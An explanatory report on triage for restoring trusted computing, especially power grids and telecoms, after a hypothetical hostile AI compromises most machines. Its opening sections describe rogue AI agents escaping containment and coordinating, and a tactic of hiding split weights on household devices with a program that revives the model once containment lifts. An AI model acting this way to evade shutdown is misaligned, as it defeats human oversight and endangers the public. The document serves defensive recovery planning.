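# Which computing functions to restore first when trusted hardware, software and auditors are scarce

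## Why an order of restoration is needed

Power grids, telephone networks, hospitals, banks and armed forces all run on computers, and their operators have plans for when some of those computers fail. Few of those plans cover a hostile AI compromising most of the computers. A hostile AI here means an AI system that acts against human control, has compromised computers, and may still have copies of itself running or dormant. If one spread widely through a country, nobody could say with confidence which machines were still clean. Engineers would have to rebuild trustworthy computing from whatever they could still rely on, which would be too little to rebuild everything at once, so somebody would have to decide what to restore first.

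No society has had to recover from a compromise of all its machines, though smaller incidents of this kind happened in 2026. ABC News' *Worries about an AI internet takeover gain new urgency among doomsday scenarios* (2026) describes runaway AI agents that got onto the internet that summer and, in at least one instance, coordinated with one another there. *Clarifying types of rogue AI activity* (Sourbut, 2026) sorts such activity into four types. AI systems have already broken into other people's computers and out of the environments meant to contain them. The other two types, full escape and infiltration by an AI insider, remain hypothetical, and the compromise of a whole society's machines is more remote still. *Containing AI Agents Is Not the Same as Controlling Them* (Verma, 2026) argues that the ability to detect a loss of control has not kept pace with what the systems can do. Late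 detection makes recovery harder because the intruder has had longer to spread.

The first response would be to contain the AI by cutting networks, data centres or electric power. This may be slow. *Pulling the Plug on Rogue AI* (Colgan, Bradley and colleagues, 2026) concludes that US officials could not currently cut an escaped system's electricity both quickly and lawfully. Investigators might not find the hardware, and in two recent events on-site backup power kept data centres running when they lost their grid connection.

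Even successful containment does not remove the AI. *AI Loss of Control Incident Management* (Gruetzemacher, 2026), one of several published plans for responding to a loss of control of AI, therefore treats threat neutralization as a separate step, in which responders remove the hostile AI so that containment can end safely. An AI might split its weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) across many household devices and leave behind a small program that monitors the news and restarts the model when authorities relax containment. Gruetzemacher grants that the computing load and delays might be excessive. But if authorities lift containment before removing the AI, they face roughly the same threat as before, from an AI that has learned from a failed attempt.

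### Three shortages

Trusted resources are the hardware, software and people that a society can still rely on after the compromise, and each is scarce for a different reason.

NIST's *Developing Cyber-Resilient Systems*, a handbook from the US government's standards institute, describes implants in firmware, the built-in code that starts a device before its operating system loads, and chips whose designs an attacker altered before manufacture. Wiping the disk removes neither. Heather Adkins, then Google's director of information security and privacy, said at a workshop published as the National Academies' *Recoverability as a First-Class Security Objective* (2018) that her own computer held more than 20 pieces of firmware, which she had to trust despite knowing virtually nothing about them. A computer that has sat in a sealed box since before the compromise is more likely to be trustworthy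 than one that has been online, but nobody stores enough of them to supply a country.

Clean software is scarce partly because attackers can compromise the tools used to build it. A compiler turns the source code that people write into the instructions a machine runs. NIST points out that an attacker who controls the compiler can insert malicious code without touching the source. A team could read every line of a program's source code, find nothing wrong, and still produce a compromised copy.

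People who can check systems are also scarce. Adkins told the workshop about a 2011 break-in at the systems that hosted development of Linux, whose code is in billions of devices. The response included checking 15 million lines of code for back doors. At an assumed careful reading pace of 200 lines an hour, that would take 75,000 hours, or about 40 people working for a year. According to a footnote in the National Academies proceedings, even this check would probably fail against a sophisticated adversary. A system's audit cost, meaning the cost of the trusted labour and time needed to check it before anyone relies on it, can easily exceed the cost of the system itself.

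Adkins hoped that machine learning would one day flag suspicious changes so that people could focus their effort where it was most needed. That would help a great deal here if the model were trustworthy, but after a hostile AI has been loose, the same scarce auditors would first have to check that it is.

### Where ordinary disaster recovery stops fitting

Recovery planning for single organisations is well established. NIST's guide to recovering from cyber events tells an organisation to keep a complete inventory of its assets, rank them by importance, and restore them in a planned sequence from clean backups or by rebuilding. An organisation without the expertise can call in a trustworthy outside party. The guide also warns that starting recovery before investigators know how far an intruder has reached may alert the intruder. Adkins thought the advice excellent for an ideal world but impractical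 for overworked security teams. However, the guide depends on several things that a hostile AI would take away.

Clean backups are one of the scarce resources. Tim Roxey, then chief security officer of the body that oversees the reliability of North America's power grid, told the same workshop that an intruder in an industrial control system goes unnoticed for 100 days on average, and sometimes for years or permanently. So a backup from last month may well be compromised. A backup from two years ago is more likely to be clean, but it lacks any changes made since.

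Another is a known extent of damage. Richard Danzig of Johns Hopkins University observed at the workshop that everyone can tell when a hurricane is over, but the end of a cyberattack is much less obvious because the attacker may only have changed course. NIST similarly distinguishes its approach from older kinds of resilience engineering, which assume that people can detect a disruption. In its handbook, NIST tells designers to assume that a capable adversary will get in and stay in, that nobody can be certain of having removed it, and that it may come back. It adds that sometimes the best available outcome is to slow the adversary long enough to finish the essential job.

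A firm hit by an attack can hire outside experts whose laptops work. If the compromise covers the whole country, the experts' laptops are suspect too.

An opponent can also undo restoration by reinfecting a cleaned system, usually through its connection to an uncleaned one. The simplest example is Mirai, malware that spread through internet-connected household devices in 2016. It was stored only in working memory, so a reboot removed it. But CISA, the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency, warned owners to change the default password before reconnecting, because the device could otherwise be quickly reinfected. Larger organisations make the same mistake in less obvious ways. Adkins had seen someone unwittingly plug a quarantined network back into the live one. NIST describes an organisation that rebuilds its directory of users while the adversary still holds an account that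 can manage it, which undoes the whole effort.

A compromised machine can also misreport its own condition. Ivanti, which sells remote-access products, supplied a tool to check its devices for tampering. CISA (2024) and partner agencies reported that attackers could prevent the tool from detecting a compromise, and that an intruder might keep the highest level of access even after a factory reset. Ivanti sharply disagreed, according to the security news site CyberScoop, but CISA had seen the tool miss compromises in several real incidents and had also tested it in a laboratory.

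In April 2026 CISA and its British counterpart described FIRESTARTER, a back door in Cisco firewalls that survives patching. According to CyberScoop, when the device is told to shut down or restart, the malware copies itself elsewhere and rewrites the list of start-up programs so that it runs again. Firewalls that attackers had reached before Cisco issued its patches in September 2025 could be fully up to date and still carry it. Cisco recommends completely reinstalling the device's software. Where owners have confirmed a compromise, it tells them to distrust every setting on the device and to generate new keys and certificates.

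Attackers did all this to commercial equipment while its maker was looking for them, and we should expect at least as much from a hostile AI. A machine therefore can't be relied on to show that it is clean. People and equipment that are already trusted have to check it from outside, and they are scarce and needed for every restoration. A function that is restored early and then connected to machines that aren't clean may use up its share of these resources and still be lost.

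### What counts as recovered

Butler Lampson, a computer scientist at Microsoft Research, opened the 2018 workshop by defining a successful recovery as one that regains a system's availability, integrity and confidentiality, according to the National Academies proceedings.

Availability means that normal service comes back quickly. Integrity means that hardware and software return to a state that is both safe and current, which Lampson noted is hard to achieve. A hostile AI makes it much harder. An old copy of a program from a vault may be free of tampering but full of security holes that the AI knows how to use, while the newest version fixes those holes but arrived through channels the AI could have reached. Confidentiality is the hardest to regain because leaked information cannot be made secret again. Operators can replace leaked passwords and keys, but not information such as a patient's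 medical history.

According to a footnote to the definition, "degraded or minimum essential services" may be an important interim step toward normal service. This matters little in an ordinary outage, but when trusted resources are this scarce, the interim could last a long time, and most of the argument about order is about which minimum services to bring back. Lampson also wanted recovery to work alongside punishment, so that fear of being caught would deter attackers. It is hard to see how the threat of jail would deter a hostile AI, so defenders would have to rely mostly on recovery.

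### Triage, functions and dependencies

Triage means deciding who or what to serve first, later or not at all when there is not enough for everyone. The same reasoning used in emergency medicine applies to computers. NIST justifies ranking assets even in normal times on the grounds that many organisations lack the resources to protect everything equally well.

The order of restoration should depend on how long each function can wait as well as how important it is. Danzig suggested asking how long each sector can tolerate a problem before someone detects it and recovers from it. According to the National Academies proceedings, a month's shutdown may be acceptable in some settings, but delays could be catastrophic in an election, a stock market or a war. A service that cannot be down for more than a few hours may therefore need trusted equipment sooner than a more valuable one that can stand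 idle for a month.

A restoration order should rank functions, not the computer systems that deliver them. A function is a service society needs, such as dispatching power or matching blood to patients. In Lampson's example of a smart traffic light, the function is to keep crossing traffic apart. The code needed for this has two rules: at least one direction is always red, and a light stays yellow for three seconds before it turns red. Lampson proposed keeping those rules physically separate from the rest of the software so that nothing else could override them.

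A city short of auditors could check only a traffic light's minimal core and leave everything else switched off. The minimal core is the smallest set of hardware and code that still delivers the essential part of the function and that someone can check. The city could also choose manual operation and put a police officer at the junction, which requires no trusted computing. Lampson warned that separating this core from the rest would be harder in something as complicated as a self-driving car, and a national grid is more complicated than that.

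Functions also have dependencies, which are things that must work before those functions can be restored. In NIST's example, staff often have to recover the server that confirms users' identities before they can recover files or messages. Other dependencies never appear on a network diagram. For example, one person may take a result from system A and mail it to a colleague, who types it into system B. An inventory of computers would miss that link, and the people restoring system B would discover it when the numbers stopped arriving. Dependencies can also be circular, as when telephone exchanges need electricity and the engineers restoring the electricity need telephones.

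### Four questions, and the limits of the cases

Since nobody has restored a society after a hostile AI, the evidence has to come from lesser events, exercises and plans. The same four questions apply to each:

1. What came first, and why?
2. What did it depend on?
3. What ran without computers?
4. What did people check before using it, and how?

Answers to the third question may be going out of date. At the 2018 workshop, Bob Blakley of Citigroup worried that staff who rely on AI lose the skill to do the work themselves, so when the AI breaks they can neither fix it nor keep serving customers. A hospital that managed on paper in 2021 might find that harder now.

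All of the cases are analogies, but Adkins gave some reason to take them seriously. Asked whether attacks by nation-states call for a different kind of recovery, Adkins said the process is largely the same whatever the cause. Danzig was warier, because most resilience practices grew out of events limited in time and space, and cyberattacks do not stay within those limits. Adkins's answer seems a fair guide to what should come first, since a hospital needs electricity before it needs electronic records, whatever caused the outage. Danzig's caution fits better when estimating how long each step will take and whether the restoration will last.

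The power-restoration exercises on Plum Island, New York, are the closest precedent because attackers kept working against the engineers as they restarted a grid. However, the attackers were role-players on a test network, and everyone knew the exercise would end. Ireland's health service faced a real adversary in 2021, a criminal gang after money, but most of the country's other computers stayed usable and help could come from outside. The Iberian blackout of 2025 and the fire in a South Korean government data centre the same year involved no adversary, so nobody had to wonder whether one controlled the surviving machines. Bank data vaults and the US rules on which communication circuits to repair first are standing arrangements, but they were designed for a failed bank or a damaged network, not for a country in which every computer is suspect. The plans for losing control of AI are designed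 for the right adversary, but nobody has yet had to carry one out.

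## Grid control: the Plum Island exercises in restarting power under cyberattack

Most other functions need electricity, so the power grid is the obvious candidate to restore first. From 2017 to October 2020, the US Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency (DARPA) ran seven exercises in restarting a dead grid under cyberattack. Most took place on Plum Island, a government-owned island off Long Island, New York.

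### How a black start works

A large power station needs electricity to start. A coal plant has to run conveyors, crushers and fans before it generates anything, and the pumps and fans of a steam plant can need as much as a tenth of the plant's output. Normally this electricity comes from the grid. If the whole grid is dead, engineers have to do a black start, which means restarting without any outside power. Sobczak (2018), in *Grid planners put 'black start' technology to the test*, quotes Gary Seifert, an engineer who helped build the test grid on Plum Island, as saying that any generator above 30 or 40 megawatts needs a smaller one to start it. The procedure builds up from there:

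1. Someone uses a battery to start a small generator, usually a diesel or gas unit. A hydroelectric station also works, because it needs little more than the power to open its gates.
2. Crews connect the generator to a nearby substation, then to the next one, and so on. Engineers call this chain a cranking path, or crank path. At each substation somebody closes the breakers, the heavy switches that connect a line or cut it off.
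3. The path reaches a larger power station, which uses the supply to run its own pumps and fans and start its main generators.
4. Operators connect customers in small blocks as more generation becomes available.
5. If crews have restarted several separate areas, operators match their frequencies and join them.

Throughout the restart, operators have to keep supply and demand in balance. If they connect too much load at once, the generators slow down, the frequency of the current falls, and automatic protection may disconnect the generators, forcing operators to start again almost from the beginning. To avoid this, operators add generation and load in increments, according to *Talking After Lights Out* (2021), which proposes an emergency communications network for grid recovery. Demand can also be higher than before the blackout. After a long summer outage, for example, buildings are warm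 and their air conditioners all come on together.

Few of these steps strictly need a computer. A person can start a diesel generator, close a breaker at the substation and read a meter on the wall. For balancing, whoever runs the generator has to know when a colleague miles away is about to connect the next few streets, and a telephone or radio is enough for that. Operators normally do the switching from a control room through SCADA (supervisory control and data acquisition), the computers and links that show the state of distant equipment and send it commands. Without SCADA, somebody has to drive to each substation to do it by hand.

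Computers are harder to replace in planning. Before each step, engineers have to work out whether the lines and generators can handle it. According to DARPA's *Technologies to Rapidly Restore the Electrical Grid after Cyberattack Come Online* (2021), engineers who lose SCADA or their energy management software spend weeks building models of tens of thousands of points on the grid by hand. They usually need several servers and have to work from incomplete data.

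### The November 2018 exercise

The exercises were part of RADICS (Rapid Attack Detection, Isolation and Characterization Systems), a programme that began with a $77 million funding announcement in 2015. The programme aimed to restore service within seven days of a major attack, according to Daily Energy Insider's *Perspecta Labs assists DARPA with simulated cyberattack on Plum Island*. Unlike most cybersecurity research, RADICS started from the premise that an attack had already succeeded. Geller (2026), in *Major critical infrastructure disruptions are inevitable, acting CISA chief says*, reports that the US government has since moved its cybersecurity strategy in the same direction, away from prevention and toward resilience.

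According to Defense One's *Pentagon Researchers Test 'Worst-Case Scenario' Attack on US Power Grid*, the first two exercises took place in laboratories and the third was a small one on the island. The fourth, from 1 to 7 November 2018, is the best documented because DARPA invited reporters. Engineers had built an isolated grid from small substations in trailers, joined by 13.2-kilovolt overhead lines. More than 100 people took part. Operators from real utilities had to restore the power, seven groups of researchers supplied tools and protected the operators' work, and a red team playing the attackers tried to undo that work.

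In the scenario, a cyberattack had shut down the region's power a month earlier, and the backup batteries at power stations and substations had run out. Two fictional companies, Utility A and Utility B, each had to start from a diesel generator. On the first day the Energy Secretary ordered Utility B to keep Building 257 powered whatever else happened. The organisers had declared this abandoned laboratory critical to national defence. They set up inflatable dancing figures above it, the kind car dealers use, so that anyone could see from a distance whether the power was on.

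Utility B started by assuming it could trust none of its computers. It switched to manual operation and sent workers out to flip switches, which got power to Building 257 and the substation that supplied it. Meanwhile, Utility A built a crank path to help Utility B. By the sixth day, according to CyberScoop's *Mock grid, real threats*, the teams had synchronised the two systems but were struggling to keep them stable. Some of the 40 or 50 breakers were compromised and communicated badly.

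Later that day the organisers released malware that erased data, and the teams had to rebuild much of their network configuration. Utility B lost power. Operators had to restore power to the building by routing electricity, substation by substation, from the utility that was still running. They succeeded by the end of the seventh day, while ransomware and other attacks continued.

This success shows that people can restart a small grid under attack, but it is little evidence of how long restarting a real one would take. Walter Weiss, who ran the programme for DARPA, told Defense One that the red team had prepared about ten days of attacks for a seven-day exercise and made things harder whenever the defenders did well, so the operators were always likely to finish just in time. Real grids also have far more transmission lines, which run at much higher voltages. Tim Roxey told the National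 Academies workshop that North America has roughly 4,500 power companies and more than 58,000 substations.

### The legal power to put one building first

The order about Building 257 was practice for using a legal authority that Congress created in 2015, when it added a section to the Federal Power Act. The section lets the Energy Secretary issue emergency orders once the President has declared a grid security emergency. According to a notice in the Federal Register (2018), such an emergency could result from a physical attack, a cyberattack, an electromagnetic pulse or a solar storm. An attack by a hostile AI over a network would presumably count as a cyberattack.

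The Code of Federal Regulations sets out the procedures in *Internal Procedures for Issuance of a Grid Security Emergency Order* (2018). An order can bind any owner, user or operator of critical electric infrastructure. It expires after 15 days unless the President confirms in writing that the emergency, or the need for the measures, continues. A utility that breaks a reliability standard to comply with an order is exempt from penalties unless it was grossly negligent. This exemption matters in a restart because an order may require a utility to depart from the plan its regulator expects it to follow. Weiss told Sobczak that the Department of Energy can tell a utility to put a particular site ahead of its normal black-start plan, restoring power there first and keeping it on.

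The Energy Secretary also has an older and broader emergency power, dating from 1935. Section 202(c) of the same act allows the department to require almost any temporary change to how the electricity system operates, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Federal Power Act*. The department used this power in May 2025 to stop a Michigan utility from retiring a power plant, a case discussed in the law review article *The President and the Power Grid*.

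So the United States already has the authority to change the sequence of a restart, but the procedures don't rank sites and leave the choice to the Secretary. They also depend on some communications still working. The department must send the order to the utility by the fastest means available. A utility that finds the order unclear or technically impossible must ask for clarification in writing, and the department posts the request on its website. After a general compromise, the Secretary might need to send the order by courier, and the utility would need some way to tell that it was genuine.

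An order like this also diverts resources from the restart. Seifert pointed out that Utility B had to keep both its control centre and the critical building running. It could not use the generation and crews it committed to the building to extend the crank path, so a Secretary who named dozens of critical sites on the first day could slow the whole restart.

### Seeing and talking without the normal systems

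Weiss said that an attack on a grid can give operators false information as well as make equipment malfunction. For example, a control screen might show that a substation has power when it has none. Operators would then not send power there, and a whole area could stay dark.

Several of the RADICS tools therefore relied on physical measurements rather than the control system's reports. T&D World's *Situational Awareness for Black Start Recovery* (2020) describes how one of them, GridState, handled a suspicious breaker command. GridState monitored network traffic and detected a command telling the breaker to operate. It measured the voltage on the far side to check whether the breaker was actually open or closed, then alerted an operator, who asked the SCADA operator whether the command was genuine. If it wasn't, a technician drove out, switched the breaker to local mode and set it by hand.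 Most breakers ignore SCADA commands in local mode, so the attacker could not simply reverse the repair.

Craig Miller, chief scientist of the association of rural electric cooperatives that developed GridState, wrote in the article that GridState had provided the information needed for recovery in every exercise. Weiss was less positive about the tools as a whole. Some had not performed as planned, and others had worked but presented results in a form grid operators couldn't easily use. Researchers also had a weather balloon that could detect from 500 feet up where current was flowing, but rain kept it on the ground when the reporters visited.

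A compromised control computer can't falsify the voltage reading on a separate instrument. But GridState was itself a computer running machine-learning software, so auditors would have to check it too. A simple voltmeter needs much less checking, but the technician using it can only be at one substation at a time.

Another team tried to detect malware without touching the infected device. Its sensor picked up the faint radio signals that a grid controller gives off while running, and compared them with those the controller gives off when running its normal software. In its first exercise, the sensor was too fragile and its readings were too uncertain. By the last one, it was contributing alerts, according to DARPA. The method requires a recording of the normal signals, made before the compromise or from a controller known to be clean.

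The researchers communicated using mobile phones and other equipment on local networks that had no connection to the internet or the public telephone system. The National Guard supplied radios. DARPA's *RADICS* explains that the networks were isolated because an attacker may keep attacking over the network during recovery to delay it. Crews can coordinate over the public network in an ordinary local outage, but here they needed a separate network before they could safely begin recovery.

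The programme also produced a tool for the planning problem. SUGAR (Simulation with Unified Grid Analyses and Renewables), from Carnegie Mellon University, models the grid as an electrical circuit. *SUGAR-R* (2019) adapts it to restarting a grid whose SCADA is compromised or missing. Engineers can enter field measurements into the model as crews take them, check whether the next step of the crank path is safe, and change the route if it isn't. DARPA reported that this cut modelling time from several days to seconds or minutes on a standard laptop.

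One clean laptop is much easier to find and check than several servers and their usual control-room software, so SUGAR is a good candidate for part of a minimal core. It was only a prototype in 2021, and it still needs an accurate description of the grid. *Optimal electric grid black start restoration subject to intentional threat* (2022), from Sandia National Laboratories, warns that restoration models usually assume that operators know the state of the network and can see and control all of it. An attack may leave them unable to do either. A utility would need a copy of its grid data from before the compromise, and crews would have to inspect the equipment to confirm that the data still matched it.

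The exercise also showed how quickly a restart can use up experts' time. Researchers spent a whole day investigating a suspected attack that turned out to be an oddity in the grid's normal behaviour. Many of the tools worked only when the people who had built them came to adjust them, which on Plum Island meant waiting an hour or two for a ferry. In a real blackout, according to Defense One, a few overworked specialists would be travelling between sites and the wait could be days.

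In DARPA's seventh and last exercise, held over five days in October 2020, three fictional utilities had to feed power to each other. Volunteers from real utilities and the National Guard, rather than the researchers, operated the tools. Weiss regarded this handover as the main change from earlier exercises.

### What DARPA left unsolved

At the end of the programme, responders still had no good way to connect to an infected device in the field, see what it was doing under the attacker's control, or apply a fix. DARPA noted that grid devices did not yet support forensics, meaning extracting and preserving evidence of an intrusion, and were difficult to take off the grid to examine elsewhere. The research company SRI International was designing a physical port that would let authorised staff check a device's memory and copy its contents. It was sharing the design with manufacturers and the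 Energy Department to start a discussion, so older devices would not have had the port.

This gap strongly affects the order of restoration, because auditors cannot establish that a controller is clean if nobody can inspect it. The utility has to replace the controller, which requires spare parts, bypass it by hand, which requires people, or keep using it knowing that it may be compromised. The last option may be tolerable if someone has put the breaker into local mode and an independent meter shows the state of the line.

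Reinfection was a constant worry for the same reason, and Miller wrote that it could happen almost immediately. A crank path carries electricity from one substation to the next, and malware can spread along it too if crews also restore the data links. Teams therefore advanced in small steps and checked each one. Weiss told CyberScoop that crews who restored links without securing them first risked more trouble.

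The Department of Energy has continued to run exercises on the island under the name Liberty Eclipse. *DOE trains utilities, protection teams to defend the grid on Plum Island* (Huffman, 2026) describes three teams defending live substations, on a standalone grid with its own communications, against continuous attacks. The department's *Powering Resilience* (2025) reports six scenarios and more than 250 participants from over 20 organisations. Both accounts mainly cover detecting attacks and responding to them with the tools utilities already use, and neither describes a restart after a month without power.

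### Ukraine in December 2015

Attackers had already caused a real but much smaller blackout of this kind. On 23 December 2015 they used the control systems of three Ukrainian electricity distribution companies to open breakers at more than 50 substations, cutting power to about 225,000 customers. Idaho National Laboratory's *Precursor Analysis Report* (2022) describes staff at one company watching the cursors on their screens move as the attackers opened the breakers.

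The attackers had also prepared to obstruct the recovery. They overwrote the firmware of the devices that carried commands from the control room to the substations, wiped computers with a program called KillDisk, and flooded one company's call centre with calls. They also scheduled a shutdown of the backup power for a telephone system, which made it harder for responders to communicate. *Analysis of the Cyber Attack on the Ukrainian Power Grid* (2016), by the security training institute SANS and the US electricity industry's information-sharing centre, E-ISAC, points out that the firmware attack prevented staff from closing the breakers remotely even if they recovered their workstations.

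The companies took SCADA offline and sent engineers to the substations, and power was back in six hours. Behr and Sobczak write in *Utilities Look Back To The Future For Hands-On Cyberdefense* that this was possible because the substations still had manual controls from the Soviet era.

The companies restored power in an afternoon and evening, but more than two months later they were still operating their substations by hand because the computers that normally controlled them were not yet back in service. Customers had electricity throughout those months, although the companies had less control over their networks than usual.

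In Ukraine, the attackers hit local distribution companies and the rest of the national grid stayed live, which gave engineers an important advantage over those at Plum Island. They had only to close breakers to reconnect customers to a working supply, and didn't need a black start, a crank path or a model of the whole system. The six hours are a reasonable guide to how quickly crews can work through a few dozen substations by hand, but not to how long restarting a national grid would take.

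Restoring power also didn't establish that the attackers had gone. Michael Assante, who co-wrote the SANS analysis, asked in E&E News how another utility would know that no malware remained in its systems after such an attack. The analysis recommends preparing a "cyber blackstart", in which a utility rebuilds its computers from bare hardware up to the level needed for critical service. The utility would need vaulted copies of its control logic and firmware, and enough spare parts. The analysis also suggests running the grid as separate islands if some equipment can't be recovered quickly.

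### Should the grid come first?

The argument for restoring the grid first is that many other functions depend on it and restarting it takes a long time. Delay also makes the restart harder, because the batteries at power stations and substations run down. Ukraine's experience suggests that a restart can begin with relatively few trusted computers. It immediately needs field crews, fuel, voice communications, independent meters and one or two clean laptops for planning. Auditors could leave the full SCADA system until later and spend the time on functions that have no manual alternative.

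Keeping one person at a substation to operate it by hand for all 168 hours of the week would take 4.2 people working 40 hours each. For North America's 58,000 substations, that would be about 244,000 people. Many substations would not need someone there all the time, and crews could visit several in a shift, but months of manual operation would still take a very large amount of labour. Trusted controls should go first to the substations that crews have to operate most often or can't reach quickly.

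Backup generators are a good reason to connect a hospital later than a water works that has none, but a much weaker reason to delay the black start itself. A generator runs only while its fuel lasts, and the equipment that pumps and delivers fuel may itself need grid power. If a hospital has fuel for five days and the crank path will take four days to reach it, the crews must start within one day. Telephone companies also have backup generators, but they are a special case because the restart depends on their service unless the crews have their own radios, as they did on Plum Island.

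A more serious worry is that restored power may also feed the adversary's machines. Governments may even have cut the power deliberately to contain the adversary. Operators have some control over this during a black start, because they have to reconnect customers in blocks. They could start with a block that contains a hospital and leave a data centre disconnected. The method is crude, since one local line may supply a clinic, an office full of servers and several hundred homes that contain compromised devices. Operators also can't refuse every doubtful customer, because they need some load to balance the generators. Crews could switch off equipment building by building before the power returns, or keep the data networks down after it does, but both require staff. If responders think an area holds running copies of the AI, it may be right to leave that area dark for longer and move its patients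 out.

Grid controllers with hidden malware start up again when their substation gets power, so before crews energise a substation, they should disconnect its controllers' data links and put its breakers into local mode.

It is uncertain whether crews could do this on a newer grid. Ukraine's engineers had old manual controls to fall back on. Assante and Roxey, with their colleague Andy Bochman, argued for returning the most important grid operations to analogue devices, partly because analogue devices were so reliable. In a modern substation, the relays that trip a breaker when a line develops a fault are usually small computers. A worker who closes the breaker by hand may still depend on a compromised relay to protect the line, or find that the relay keeps reopening the breaker.

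Solar panels, batteries and most wind turbines add a further difficulty because they feed the grid through inverters, electronic devices whose software shapes the current. An operator can adjust a diesel generator by hand but can't do an inverter's job manually. *Power Distribution System Blackstart Restoration Using Renewable Energy* (2025) describes a way to restart local networks from such sources that relies on inverters, automation and good information about the state of the network. In 2020 a 69-megawatt wind farm in Scotland restarted part of the grid using software that made its inverters imitate a conventional generator. On a grid that restarts this way, the inverter software is part of the minimal core. If many sites used the same model of inverter, auditors could examine its code once, but someone would still have to confirm that every unit was running that code, which is the inspection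 problem that DARPA left open.

Grid planning is starting to depend on AI too. Federal News Network's *Energy Department leans on AI to harden the grid, military installations* (2026) reports that the department uses AI to find weaknesses in the grid and to model how critical systems depend on one another. Planners of a restart would want a map of those dependencies, but it would be just as useful to an attacker, and nobody could safely rely on a digital copy after a compromise. A utility could print the map now and have its engineers check it on site.

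Recent evidence doesn't show how much harder a newer grid would be to restart by hand. The published accounts of the 2025 exercise don't report anyone trying it, and the Iberian blackout of the same year involved no attack on the control systems. Utilities could test this fairly cheaply by disconnecting the SCADA links on a quiet day and sending crews to operate the substations by hand. Any site the crews couldn't operate would need spare controllers from a trusted store or an early audit.

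## Communications and defence: the Iberian blackout and US priority rules for circuits

The crews on Plum Island had their own radios and local networks. On 28 April 2025, engineers in Spain and Portugal had to restart two real national grids while the batteries powering the public telephone networks ran down.

The mainland grids of Spain and Portugal collapsed at 12:33 Spanish time. ENTSO-E's *28 April 2025 Blackout* (2026), a summary of the investigation by Europe's association of grid operators, describes voltage rising quickly as generators in Spain disconnected one after another. According to Digital Substation, Spain lost 25,638 megawatts of demand and Portugal 5,900, which was all the demand on both grids.

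### The order of the restart

All times below are in Spanish time. Most come from the Spanish government's official inquiry (Gobierno de España). The times for the first and last Spanish substations come from the grid operator, Red Eléctrica (2025), and the number of islands and the time Portugal finished come from Power Peak Digest. An island is an area of live grid not yet connected to the others.

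| Time | What operators did |
|---|---|
| 12:43 | Energised the first substation, Hernani in the Basque Country, from France |
| 13:31 | Formed an island at Ribarroja to guarantee power for auxiliary equipment |
| 14:34 | Restarted the southern island when power returned from Morocco |
| 14:46 | Secured outside power for the auxiliary equipment of every nuclear plant |
| 15:14 | Connected the first thermal generating unit |
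| 15:30 | Had eight black-start islands running in Spain |
| 17:49 | Joined the Duero and Basque islands |
| 18:36 | Sent power to Portugal for the first time |
| 19:53 | Joined Catalonia to the Basque Country |
| 23:32 | Had 21 thermal units running and about half of Spain's demand back |
| 00:22 | Finished restoring Portugal's transmission grid |
| 00:30 | Finished reconnecting Madrid |
| 04:00 | Energised the last of Spain's transmission substations |
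| 07:00 | Reached 99.95% of Spain's demand |
| 14:36 | Declared supply fully restored and ended the state of emergency |

Spain had power at its first substation after ten minutes because the French grid was still running. Gouverneur (2025), in *Blackout in Spain and Portugal on 28 April 2025*, explains that Spain first drew power from its links with France and Morocco, then added black starts, in which power stations restart without outside power. Portugal began with black starts at two power stations and took power from Spain later. The first Portuguese station started only at 16:11, more than three and a half hours after the collapse. Several Spanish plants with a duty to black-start could not do so stably, and joined the grid only when power reached them from elsewhere. A country recovering from a hostile AI might have no live neighbour, or a neighbour that refuses to connect to it, so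 Portugal's first few hours are the better guide to how that country's restart would begin.

Operators rebuilt the backbone of the grid and reconnected customers in blocks as generation allowed, so when a town got power back depended more on its position on the network than on who lived there. Nuclear plants were a clear exception. A reactor still needs cooling after it shuts down, and although the plants had backup generators for this, operators gave them outside power hours before most homes got any. Operators ran the grid for a day and a half without the electricity market, which stayed suspended until trading resumed for 30 April. This suggests that auditors could safely leave the market's computers until later.

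Nobody knew on the day whether an attacker had caused the blackout. Seven weeks later, on 16 June, the government's committee agreed its report, which found no sign of a cyberattack. Its investigators looked back at most seven days, which is short compared with the 100 days that Roxey gives as the average time to notice an intruder. They relied on records that companies supplied voluntarily, and some companies did not collect their logs in one place. The operators were right to restore power without waiting for an answer, because the harm from a blackout grows every hour. After an attack by a hostile AI, they would also have to restart before the audit, but with the data links between substations switched off.

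### How long the telephones lasted

Home internet failed at once because broadband routers had no power. People turned to their mobiles, which added traffic to networks already on backup power. Kehoe (2025), in *From Vulnerability to Resilience*, used signal readings from a large sample of phones to measure mobile service in Portugal. More than 10% of users had no service within two hours, and more than a third had none by the evening.

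The blackout affected Portugal's four operators very differently. More than 90% of subscribers to DIGI, a newer network concentrated in cities, lost service within four hours, and the network remained severely impaired for over a day. Vodafone's losses rose in steps as batteries of different sizes ran out, reaching almost 70% of subscribers after eight hours. The share without service peaked at nearly 30% on NOS and just over 16% on MEO, which had large batteries at many of its sites. No operator in Spain fared nearly as badly as DIGI or Vodafone in Portugal.

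Kehoe thinks DIGI's long outage probably began in its core network, the central computers that its calls and data pass through. The core matters even more if the danger is a hostile AI, which could shut down or eavesdrop on a whole network from those few machines. Auditors would therefore have to check the core before any masts.

All the operators made their batteries last longer by dropping features. They switched off 5G, whose most powerful radios draw two to three times as much electricity as a basic 4G radio, gave priority to calls and texts, and reduced transmission power where few people were connected. This resembles cutting a network back to a minimal core, but the operators chose what to drop by how much power it used, whereas auditors would want to drop whatever contained the most code. Switching off a 5G antenna saves a lot of electricity but may do little to reduce the amount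 of software in the network's core.

Callers in Portugal had great difficulty reaching the emergency number, 112, from fixed lines, but could get through wherever at least one mobile network still worked, according to the communications regulator's findings in Lusa's *Portugal* (2025). Portugal Resident's *Future power blackouts* reports that the power failure also disrupted communication between emergency services, authorities and civil protection staff, and that the government ordered a study on urgently replacing SIRESP, the emergency services' own digital radio network. Hospitals switched to generators and mostly kept working, though it is less clear how they reached ambulance crews and one another. A 77-year-old woman who depended on a ventilator at home died after its battery ran out. According to Portuguese state television, the ambulance service did not reach her in time.

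INESC TEC's *The blackout that left millions unreachable across the Iberian Peninsula* lists FM broadcasting, mobile networks and SIRESP as the communications systems people discussed most after the blackout. FM is a good candidate for early restoration because one transmitter covers a wide area and a cheap receiver contains little or no software to compromise. It only works in one direction, so broadcasters can use it to tell people where to find a doctor but not to take their calls.

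### The loop between power and communications

The people restarting a grid have to talk to one another, and their telephones need electricity. Batteries keep the telephones working for a few hours, so an operator may not discover this dependence until a restart takes longer than planned.

The Spanish government found that several distribution companies could not operate some of their substations remotely even after power had returned there, so they had to send crews. Control centres then had difficulty communicating with the crews, as did the national control centre with the distributors in some cases. The links were eventually fixed, but customers waited longer for power.

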